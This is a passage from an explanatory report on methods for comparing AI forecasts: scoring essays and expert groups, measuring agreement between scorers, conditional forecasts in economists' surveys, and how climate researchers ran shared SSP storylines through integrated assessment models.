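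The blanks are partly deliberate. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it will look much like 2025. They decline to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think dated scenarios make sense only to people who already share the *AI 2027* view. They also describe their thesis as partly a prescription, since they think people and institutions can still choose very different futures.

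A scorer can still map their essay despite that objection, but can get less from it. Another option is to compare assumptions. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, sets out the key assumptions behind the essay's slow timelines, and an earlier article by the same writer did this for *AI 2027*. Comparing them doesn't require dates, but it can't produce a score for 2030.

The review by Sarma and colleagues can be scored on only one of the six axes, capability. They largely assume that AI will keep improving, which suggests a 3, but this is a working assumption and they endorse no particular forecast. They exclude comparisons of countries' AI capabilities or strategies, and they treat adoption as an open dispute. On capability alone, the review is equally close to Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but that tie is uninformative. Because the review describes other people's forecasts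 and makes none of its own, the scorer should score each of those forecasts separately, using the original wherever possible.

### RAND's three groups of experts

Sarma and colleagues sort experts into three groups and trace the differences between the groups to three disputed questions, which they call cruxes. The groups do not all differ on the same axis.

People who expect scaling up today's methods to be enough for AGI point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Critics reply that today's systems still fail on unfamiliar problems, and that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle truly new kinds of task.

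It is harder to settle how fast AGI would change the economy, because each side can explain the same facts. In a METR trial, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools, though they believed they had been 20 percent faster. People who expect slow diffusion consider such results typical. Their opponents reply that electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures, and that a system able to solve its own deployment problems would be a different case.

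The third dispute is about progress after AI reaches human level. Some expect gradual gains that the public can observe, and others expect AI research to speed itself up inside a company before anyone outside notices. Still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas could delay superintelligence for a decade or more after research is fully automated.

The table condenses the answers that Sarma and colleagues give for each group. They divide the paradigm shift advocates in two.

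| Group | Are today's methods enough? | Speed of diffusion | Progress after human level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Yes, with small improvements | Probably rapid | Compressed by automated research | AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Specific innovations needed | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | No, a new paradigm is needed | Not given | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
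| Economic skeptics | No fixed view, progress may be fast | Slow | May be fast in laboratories without reaching the economy | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The first three rows differ mainly on whether today's methods are enough. The economic skeptics differ from them on diffusion and can hold any view about capability. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 from today's methods and no economic transformation before 2045 is therefore both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Sarma and colleagues recognise that diffusion is a separate dimension and allow for hybrid views, but a reader who counts the people in each of the three groups will still count some twice or put them in the wrong group. The dates in the last column don't belong on one scale, because three refer to a capability and one to its effects.

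For example, Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor when giving the economic skeptics' reasons. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that AI researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, that many basic research problems remain, and that the field may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. On that evidence, they also partly belong in the second group. They object to being called skeptics, since they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects.

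*AI 2027* only partly fits its group. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of scaling maximalism, which holds that better algorithms are incidental compared with more computing power. In the story, though, algorithms account for about half of AI progress even before automated research takes off. The decisive advances of early 2027 are two new techniques, and a few months later the leading company decides against starting new giant training runs. The story does match the group's other premise, that AI will help produce AGI by doing research. A scorer who had to cite a passage for each assumption would have noticed the mismatch on algorithms.

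Sorting forecasts by date gives different results again. Sarma and colleagues place the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the paradigm shift advocates because he thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from 2024 is about where his group's range begins, but "several years" would put him among the scaling maximalists.

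All this is easier if the analyst records an answer to each question and leaves out the group names. Three answers on today's methods, two on diffusion and three on later progress give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and the four rows cover only some of them. For example, no row covers people who expect AI to automate research and then hit a long bottleneck, a position Sarma and colleagues describe.

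The use of language models to draft the review also affects how much readers can trust the groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team repeatedly had to correct drafts that conflated distinct concepts, which is a serious fault in a classification. The team saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but admits that different models might share blind spots.

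Sarma and colleagues also state that their review is not systematic. Much of the literature consists of blogs, forum posts and reports that academic indexes don't cover, and the team chose what to include from their own knowledge of the field. Their groups are a good introduction to the arguments, but readers can't tell from them how many experts hold each view, or whether a second team would have sorted the same material into the same three groups.

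### Measuring agreement between scorers

When two people have scored the same forecasts, the obvious measure is how often they agree. This can flatter them, because two scorers who assigned forecasts at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer uses each category. Suppose two people sort 100 forecasts, and each puts 40 in Slow Burn, 30 in Augmented Growth, 20 in Take-Off and 10 in "none of these". If they had done this at random, the chance of both choosing Slow Burn for a given forecast would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the other three categories gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If they in fact agree on 70 of the 100, then

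κ = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57.

The two scorers achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, matters most when one category dominates. If there were only two categories and both scorers put 90 percent of forecasts in the same one, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.81 + 0.01). An observed agreement of 85 percent would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

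Small samples make kappa unreliable. With 100 forecasts, an approximate 95 percent interval around 0.57 runs from 0.44 to 0.70. With 20 forecasts, more than Cunningham collected, it runs from 0.28 to 0.86, which could mean almost anything from poor to excellent agreement.

The analyst should calculate kappa for each axis as well as for the final assignments, because a low figure on one axis shows where the descriptions need work. In the UK set, scorers are likely to disagree about security, since one may be thinking of accidents and the other of misuse. Weighted kappa is better for the 1 to 5 scores because it treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. "Not stated" is not on that scale, so the analyst has to report separately how often the scorers agreed that an axis was blank.

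A high kappa shows only that two people read the texts the same way. Both could give the invented forecast identical scores, apply the nearest-profile rule, and agree that it belongs in Slow Burn.

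## Asking forecasters for estimates under the same narratives

Even careful scoring can't recover a view that a forecaster never wrote down, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations for AI capability in 2030. It is easier to show forecasters the narratives and ask them for numerical estimates, as Karger and colleagues did for the US economy in a survey from October 2025 to February 2026.

### The survey

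The survey's respondents were 52 AI professionals (27 people at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers), 38 "superforecasters" who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, 69 economists, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI professionals earned $100 an hour.

All respondents read three narratives of what AI can do at the end of 2030. The table gives the main descriptors.

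| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion parts, with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Every freelance job at least as well as any human |
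| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Replaces nearly all customer service staff and runs projects lasting several days | Manages a company like a highly competent chief executive |
| Household robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it as fast as most people in any US home | Do it faster, in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

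A capability counts only if AI does the task about as reliably as a human professional and costs no more than that person's 2025 salary for the same time. The narratives don't cover adoption. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could hold it back.

Respondents then imagined that, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts would choose the narrative that best matched the world. They gave the probability that each narrative would be the panel's most common choice. Ties aside, only one narrative can be chosen most often, so the three probabilities add up to 100 percent.

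The economic questions covered growth, productivity, labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households, and about a dozen other outcomes. For most outcomes, respondents gave an overall forecast and one under each narrative, for both 2030 and 2050. The narratives stop in 2030, so respondents had to imagine another twenty years of AI progress for the 2050 forecasts.

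### Forecasts by group

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The superforecasters leaned more toward slow progress, giving it 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent. The public gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios 41, 41 and 18 percent. Karger and colleagues report in their summary that the AI professionals put 62 percent on moderate and rapid progress combined, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent. Individual economists differed much more than these averages do. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than 17 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

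The next table shows each group's median overall forecast and, after the arrow, its median under rapid progress. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 | Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 → 3.3 | 2.5 → 3.5 | 58.3 → 55.0 | 75.0 → 80.0 |
| AI professionals | 2.5 → 3.7 | 3.0 → 5.3 | 60.0 → 54.0 | 75.0 → 80.0 |
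| Superforecasters | 2.5 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 4.0 | 58.2 → 54.6 | 74.5 → 75.0 |
| Public | 2.4 → 3.5 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 60.0 → 57.7 | 75.0 → 80.0 |

US labor force participation was 62.6 percent in early 2025, and the richest tenth owned 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023. The economists forecast large changes under rapid progress, but each has a precedent. For example, the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939.

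The medians also don't show how unsure the respondents were. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist put a 10 percent chance on growth below 1 percent and another 10 percent on growth above 7 percent.

Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that experts expect growth of around 4 percent by 2050 under rapid progress. That figure combines the forecasts of economists and AI professionals. The economists' median is 3.5 percent, so quoting 4 percent as their view would overstate their forecast.

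The abstract also attributes roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. To get this figure, the team treated the difference between two narratives as AI's effect. By 2050, participation falls 7 points under rapid progress and 2.8 points under slow progress, a difference of 4.2 points. But AI keeps improving in the slow narrative too, and worlds with rapid progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Only part of the difference between the two conditional forecasts may therefore be due to AI.

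### From conditional forecasts to an overall one

With three narratives, the earlier formula for expected growth becomes

P(slow) × E(growth if slow) + P(moderate) × E(growth if moderate) + P(rapid) × E(growth if rapid),

where P is a probability and E an expected value, or mean. To calculate a mean, you multiply each possible growth rate by its probability and add up the results. You can add up the terms for each narrative separately and then combine the three subtotals, and the total stays the same.

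Averaging a forecaster's medians under each scenario, weighted by probability, doesn't generally give their overall median. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to a scenario in which growth is certain to be 2 percent and a 40 percent chance to one in which it is certain to be 6 percent. Their mean is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 percent, but their median is 2 percent, because more than half of the probability is there. The median would still be 2 percent if growth in the second scenario were 60 percent.

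This matters for the survey because Karger and colleagues asked for medians. The economists' figures happen to fit the formula well. Their median growth forecasts to 2030 are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent under the three narratives. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.47 percent, close to their overall forecast of 2.5 percent.

The formula fails for the AI professionals. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.6 percent under slow progress, 4.0 percent under moderate and 5.3 percent under rapid. They give slow progress a 38 percent probability, so the weighted sum is about 3.5 percent even if all the remaining probability goes to moderate progress, yet their median overall forecast is 3.0 percent. This does not necessarily mean the forecasters are inconsistent. A quarter of them expected growth of 10 percent or more under rapid progress, and such high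 figures raise a mean much more than a median. The group figures also combine medians from different people, which causes further errors, as with the panel's AGI dates.

One of the team's consistency checks compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted sum, treating medians as means. As the paper describes it, the check flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5 percent overall would have passed with a weighted sum of 15 percent, so the check could catch little besides typing errors.

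A stricter check flagged any overall forecast that fell outside the range of the same person's three conditional forecasts, which is impossible for both means and medians. The team invited the experts and superforecasters to revise flagged answers, and dropped any that still failed. It did not contact the public respondents, and only 261 of the 401 remain in the growth results, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. Many people who haven't made conditional forecasts before evidently need to see their inconsistencies while they can still fix them. A survey form could show respondents the weighted sum as they type.

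### Splitting a disagreement

If two forecasters give means, the formula can show how much of their disagreement is about AI progress and how much is about its effects. In an invented example, forecaster A's probabilities are close to the economists' averages, while forecaster B thinks rapid progress is much more likely and expects more growth from it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected growth |
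|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| A's growth forecasts | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.445% |
| B's probabilities | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| B's growth forecasts | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.000% |

They differ by 1.555 points. To find the part due to their probabilities, take the difference in probability for each narrative, multiply it by the average of their two growth forecasts, and add up the results:

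(−0.19 × 2.0) + (−0.07 × 2.75) + (0.26 × 4.75) ≈ 0.66 points.

For the part due to their conditional forecasts, do the reverse, multiplying the average probability by the difference in growth:

(0.295 × 0) + (0.435 × 0.5) + (0.27 × 2.5) ≈ 0.89 points.

The calculation uses averages because the result would otherwise depend on the order of the steps. If A adopts B's probabilities first, A's forecast rises by 0.36 points, because A expects little extra growth from rapid progress. If A adopts B's growth forecasts first, then adopting B's probabilities adds 0.97 points. The 0.66 is the average of these two increases.

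So agreeing about AI progress might not bring A and B much closer. They would still differ by 0.59 points if B accepted A's probabilities, and by 1.2 points, most of the original gap, if A accepted B's.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its standing expert panel. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But the forecasts of growth to 2030 were similar, at 3.0 percent under rapid progress (3.3 in the main survey) and 2.5 percent overall in both. The two samples therefore differ mostly on probabilities. Moving ten percentage points of probability to rapid progress would add only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Karger and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from the later date rather than from asking different people.

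### How much of the disagreement is about AI

The team used a related method on whole groups. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the pool into four parts. These are the economists' results for growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth under a given narrative | 78.7% |
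| Differences between forecasters about growth under a given narrative | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which narrative will come true | 4.9% |
| Differences between forecasters about which narrative will come true | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the variance is individual uncertainty. Only the 16.1 and 0.3 percent measure disagreement, and the claim that economists disagree much more about AI's effects than about its progress is based on those two figures. The gap is even larger for labour force participation in 2050, at 39.7 against 0.2 percent.

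These percentages exaggerate the contrast because variance is in squared units. In standard deviations, the two kinds of disagreement about growth to 2030 are about 0.6 and 0.08 points, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 rather than 50 to 1.

The split also leaves out the economists' widest disagreement about AI, whether progress will be slow or moderate. The team had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid narrative, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress into one category. If one economist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent and another gives them 20, 70 and 10, the calculation treats the two as agreeing about which narrative will come true. It counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

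Correcting this probably wouldn't reverse the finding. The economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are 0.6 points apart. The middle half of the economists' probability answers spans 43 percentage points, and moving that much probability from one scenario to the other would change expected growth by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the middle half of their growth forecasts under rapid progress spans 1.6 points, from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

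### The criticism of the panel question

The Forecasting Research Institute had already used the three narratives in 2025, in the first survey of its expert panel. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each narrative as the best match for the general level of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the narratives and how the institute reported the answers.

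The post argues that the slow narrative is too demanding and calls it AGI or nearly AGI. That is an exaggeration, since AI in this narrative rarely solves difficult problems. The post's case on robots is stronger, because Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. One of the panel report's authors, speaking personally, replied in the comments that other people thought AI had already reached the slow narrative. Respondents who disagree that much about present systems will also disagree about how much progress "slow" represents. Another commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking about current abilities separately.

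The survey also had no option below "slow", so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow". The report's author replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow narrative and faster than the rapid one, and that adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. The post's author was more worried about anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their answers to the range they see. If "slow" already includes housework robots, a stall may look too extreme to deserve much probability.

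Wording can affect estimates. The post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as odds and saw examples of rare events. The report's author considered this a special problem of measuring very small probabilities. The panel's published answers can't show how much the narratives anchored respondents, because everyone read the same three. Giving a random half of the respondents a version with a stall narrative would show this.

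The criticism of the reporting was more clearly right. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, which it described as a world of prize-worthy AI novels and new cancer cures, but it left out the words "best match". People who choose rapid progress as the closest of three options may still doubt that the novels and cures will appear.

The 23 percent was the average prediction of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid narrative, so it wasn't a probability either. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 40 percent of the panel will choose rapid progress and 60 percent moderate. Their predicted share for rapid progress is 40 percent, but they see no chance that it will be the most common choice. A predicted share equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous and the forecaster reports an average over the possible outcomes.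 With a unanimous panel, a forecaster who instead reports the most likely outcome would answer 0 or 100 percent.

The report's author defended the panel question because the institute can score forecasts against a future vote and reward accuracy, but agreed that the results needed the "best match" qualifier and a clearer explanation. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its forum announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

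The economists' survey avoids confusing shares with probabilities because it asked for the chance that each narrative would be the most common choice. The survey had begun before the post appeared, so this wasn't a response to it. The other problems remain. Karger and colleagues used the same narratives, again with nothing below "slow". They also showed respondents the panel's earlier averages of 30, 48 and 22 percent, which may have pulled the answers towards those numbers. They sometimes describe the economists' 14 percent as the probability of the rapid scenario "occurring", again without the qualifier.

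The "best match" wording also causes a problem for conditional forecasts. The probability of rapid progress includes every world closer to the rapid narrative than to the other two, even one where progress goes far beyond it. But when people forecast growth "assuming the rapid AI progress scenario", they may picture only the world the narrative describes.

Suppose a forecaster's 14 percent for a narrative combines a 10 percent chance of the world described, with growth of 3.3 percent, and a 4 percent chance of a far more advanced one, with growth of 15 percent. Their expected growth across the whole category is (0.10 × 3.3 + 0.04 × 15) / 0.14, or about 6.6 percent. If they answer 3.3, their conditional forecast leaves out the most extreme growth they consider possible. The questionnaire should therefore ask for growth in any world that the panel would match to the narrative.

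### What respondents fill in themselves

Respondents who imagine only the world a narrative describes still have to fill in what it leaves out. The narratives combine cognitive work with robotics, and respondents might expect fast progress in one and slow progress in the other. Karger and colleagues report that, based on the written explanations, respondents who departed from the narratives mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. They conclude that differences in interpretation probably explain little of the disagreement, though the explanations include only the assumptions that respondents thought to mention.

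Adoption is a bigger gap, and the survey includes a question about it. Generative AI assisted about 3 percent of US work hours in late 2024. For 2030, the median economist expected 8 percent under slow progress, 13 under moderate and 24 under rapid. An economist who forecasts 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress is therefore typically imagining AI that can do most work but assists with only about a quarter of work hours. The UK set lacks this combination of capable AI and slow uptake.

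Under the same rapid-progress narrative, the median economist expected AI to assist with 62 percent of work hours by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33 percent. Yet the superforecasters forecast higher growth. Either they expect more growth from each assisted hour, or they expect AI to raise growth in ways that don't involve assisting workers, such as replacing them. An analyst who compared only the growth forecasts would miss how differently the two groups expect workplaces to use AI.

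Respondents may also have made assumptions about policy. The team asked again for growth forecasts under rapid progress, this time assuming that the US adopts none of six policies, including worker retraining and a large federal AI programme, by the end of 2026. The economists' median fell from 3.3 to 3.0 percent. Some may have assumed a policy response in their first answer, but rounding or the removal of inconsistent answers could also explain such a small difference.

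### One condition instead of a narrative

A narrative sets many conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a forecast. Forecasters can instead estimate an outcome assuming that one specific thing happens. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot published in August 2025, with 10 superforecasters and 8 people experienced in AI forecasting or research.

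The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Participants forecast growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used for a model with improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs and the developer doubles the computing power, effective compute quadruples. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

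The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Participants then answered again under several hypothetical test results. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median was 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

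Another hypothetical result was a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. This changed little, since many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. Judging by these answers, a test with month-long projects would be worth building because it could help settle the argument, while another high score on day-long tasks would persuade few people.

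The formula for overall expectations applies here too, because a probability is the mean of an outcome that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A superforecaster who gives an 8 percent chance of acceleration overall, and 18 percent if AI succeeds at month-long research, can give that success at most a 44 percent chance, since 0.44 × 18 is already about 8. The pilot's figures are medians across ten people, so this limit is only a rough guide to what the group believed.

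The participants disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18 percent for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

Part of that disagreement may come from people making different assumptions about what the condition involved. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly anyway. A narrative could have specified whether AGI existed in this world. METR treats all these results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

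A single condition is easier to check than a narrative and shows which evidence would change a forecast. But it leaves respondents to imagine the rest of the world, more of which a narrative would describe. A survey can combine the two by giving everyone the same narrative, asking for a forecast, and then adding one condition and asking again, as the economists' survey did with policies. For example, economists could forecast growth under the rapid narrative, then forecast it again with the added condition that AI assists with most work hours by 2030. The difference would show how much of their caution comes from expecting slow adoption.

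## How climate modellers run different models on one storyline

A forecaster can read a narrative and give a numerical forecast, but a computer model needs numerical inputs. Modelling teams have to translate the text into numbers, and two teams may do so differently. Climate researchers faced this problem when they ran the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) through six integrated assessment models, which model the economy, energy, land use and emissions together.

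### Five narratives from two questions

In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) wanted narratives that differed in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changing climate, so they asked experts which features of a society would produce each combination. Most scenario writers work in the other direction, choosing their premises first and seeing where they lead.

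| Narrative | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Energy technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier | Moves away from fossil fuels |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate | Some renewables, continued reliance on fossil fuels |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Harder | Harder | Changes slowly, favours domestic sources |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Harder | Diversified, including low-carbon sources |
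| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier | Favours fossil fuels |

In SSP4, cutting emissions is easy and adapting to climate change is hard, while in SSP5 the reverse is true. The elite in SSP4 can cut emissions quickly, but much of the population is too poor to adapt. People in SSP5 can afford to protect themselves from most climate damage, but their economic growth depends on fossil fuels.

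Scenario designers often prefer an even number of scenarios, so that nobody can treat the middle one as the forecast. O'Neill and colleagues included a middle scenario, SSP2, because users of even-numbered sets had sometimes picked a favourite anyway. They don't consider SSP2 more likely than the others.

Working backwards ensures the set covers both difficulties, but it relies on the experts being right about what causes them. O'Neill and colleagues call these links hypotheses for later studies to test. They also note that more than one story can fit the same place in the table. For example, an alternative SSP1 could have much lower economic growth because people choose to consume less.

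### One sentence in two models

The narrative for SSP3 includes the sentence "Population growth is low in industrialized and high in developing countries." O'Neill and colleagues turned it into table entries for groups of countries, with fertility "high" everywhere except in the rich members of the OECD, where it is "low". No widely accepted theory predicts fertility in countries where it is already low, so they chose the entries for those countries to widen the range of the scenarios or to make a narrative's difficulties worse. In SSP3, few births and little immigration leave rich countries with an old population, which may cope less well with some effects of climate change.

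Demographers then used the entries in a population model that projects each country by age, sex and education. It gives 12.6 billion people in 2100 for SSP3, compared with about 7 billion for SSP1 and SSP5. All the modelling teams used the same projection (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017, *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas*). SSP3 runs of the Japanese model AIM/CGE and the American model GCAM therefore both use the 12.6 billion figure.

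The teams harmonised income in the same way. Three groups of economists projected it for every narrative, and the modellers all used one group's projections. Average income in 2100, in 2005 dollars, is around $20,000 in SSP3 and almost $140,000 in SSP5. Although SSP5 has little more than half as many people as SSP3, its economy is nearly four times as large.

Modelling teams can have to do different work to use the same income projection. A model of the whole economy usually calculates income itself, so its team has to adjust other settings, such as productivity, until the model reproduces the shared projection. A model that covers only some markets can take the projection as an input.

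Other sentences in the narratives never became shared numbers. SSP3 also has slow technological change, and groups of five to ten experts expanded such phrases into more detailed tables, still in words. Bauer (2016) went further for fuel supplies, constructing curves for the availability of coal, oil and gas under each SSP. But modellers still have to decide how slowly technology changes. If one team has the cost of solar power fall by 1 percent a year and another by 2 percent, both are reasonable readings of "slow", but after 80 years the cost is 45 percent of its starting value in the first model and 20 percent in the second.

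### How closely the models agreed

The six models ran 24 of the 30 possible combinations of model and narrative. For each narrative, the researchers chose one model's run as the "marker", a representative version for later studies that can't use them all. They looked for a model that could capture the narrative's distinctive features, and for five markers that were consistent with each other.

| Model | Part of the economy | Treatment of time | Narratives run | Marker for |
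|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM/CGE | Whole | Step by step | All five | SSP3 |
| GCAM | Selected markets | Step by step | All five | SSP4 |
| IMAGE | Mixed | Step by step | SSP1, SSP2, SSP3 | SSP1 |
| MESSAGE-GLOBIOM | Mixed | Whole period at once | SSP1, SSP2, SSP3 | SSP2 |
| REMIND-MAgPIE | Whole | Whole period at once | SSP1, SSP2, SSP5 | SSP5 |
| WITCH-GLOBIOM | Whole | Whole period at once | All five | None |

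The teams began with baselines, which assume no new climate policy and in which carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion to more than 120 billion tonnes a year. Riahi and colleagues also report radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The same simple climate model calculated the forcing for every run, so any differences in forcing come from the emissions.

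| Narrative | Marker's forcing in 2100 | Range across models | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | About 5 W/m² | 5.0 to 5.8 | 0.8 |
| SSP2 | About 6.5 W/m² | 6.5 to 7.3 | 0.8 |
| SSP3 | 7.2 W/m² | 6.7 to 8.0 | 1.3 |

Across all five narratives, baseline forcing spans 3.7 W/m², from about 5.0 to 8.7, and only SSP5 reaches 8.5. The choice of narrative therefore affects baseline forcing much more than the choice of model. The narratives' ranges still overlap, so a forcing of 7 W/m² could come from either SSP2 or SSP3.

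Some of this separation is by design, since O'Neill and colleagues wrote the narratives to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions. The study also has no comparison group, so it shows how much the models differ with shared inputs, but not how much more they would have differed without them. The ranges also come from different numbers of models (six for SSP2 but only three for SSP4), and a range usually widens as more models are added.

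The SSP1 and SSP2 markers are both at the bottom of their ranges. Riahi and colleagues warn that a marker is not a median and recommend using as many versions of each narrative as possible. A study that uses only the SSP2 marker will assume less warming than most other models project for the same narrative.

### What harmonising leaves in place

The models still disagree partly because they are structured differently. A model that solves one period at a time sets each period's investments without information about later periods. One that solves all periods together can respond to a high carbon price in 2060 by building low-carbon power stations decades earlier. Some models also leave out options that others include. REMIND-MAgPIE, the marker model for SSP5, does not include new forests planted in response to climate policy, so all its SSP5 runs have to cut emissions in other ways.

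The other source of differences is how modellers interpret the text, including words like "slow". This is hard to separate from model structure, because each team supplied both a model and an interpretation. If AIM/CGE and GCAM produce different results for SSP3, either could be the reason. Giving both teams the same value for the cost of solar power would remove one difference in interpretation, making any remaining gap easier to attribute to model structure. But harmonising every assumption would also hide uncertainty, since nobody knows how fast solar costs would fall in a world of regional rivalry.

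The cleanest way to measure the effect of a narrative is to run several narratives through one model. AIM/CGE, GCAM and WITCH-GLOBIOM each ran all five, so each model's structure stays fixed while the narrative changes. Comparing one narrative across several models shows the combined effect of model structure and of how modellers interpreted the narrative. Comparing the marker scenarios with each other isolates neither effect, because each marker pairs a different narrative with a different model.

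### Measuring the effect of policy

The SSPs leave out new climate policy on purpose. The researchers added it separately, in a matrix with the five narratives as columns and levels of forcing in 2100 as rows. The rows were 2.6, 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0 W/m². All but 3.4 came from an earlier set of climate projections, so that researchers could combine the new narratives with existing climate simulations. The lowest level is broadly consistent with limiting warming to 2 °C.

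The effect of policy is the difference between a narrative's baseline and a run of the same narrative that meets a target. For example, low-carbon sources supplied 17 percent of the world's energy in 2010 and have to supply about 60 percent by 2050 to reach 2.6 W/m². In the SSP1 baseline they reach about 30 percent without any new policy, so policy accounts for only about 30 points of the 43-point increase. In most SSP5 baselines the share falls below 17 percent, so policy has to account for more than 43 points.

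Modellers could not do this calculation with a narrative that already contained a climate treaty, because they would have no version without the treaty. The UK government's AI scenarios leave out British policy for a similar reason, but they have no second dimension for adding it back.

The narratives are not fully separate from climate policy. Policies would work differently in a cooperative world and a divided one, so Riahi and colleagues wrote a set of policy assumptions for each narrative. In SSP1, all regions cooperate from 2020. In SSP5, regions start cooperating between 2020 and 2040, and in SSP3 some poorer regions wait until 2050. They chose these assumptions mainly to reinforce how hard it is to cut emissions in each narrative. If a target costs more in SSP5 than in SSP1, later cooperation is therefore part of the reason, and running SSP5 with SSP1's policy assumptions would show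 how much it adds to the cost.

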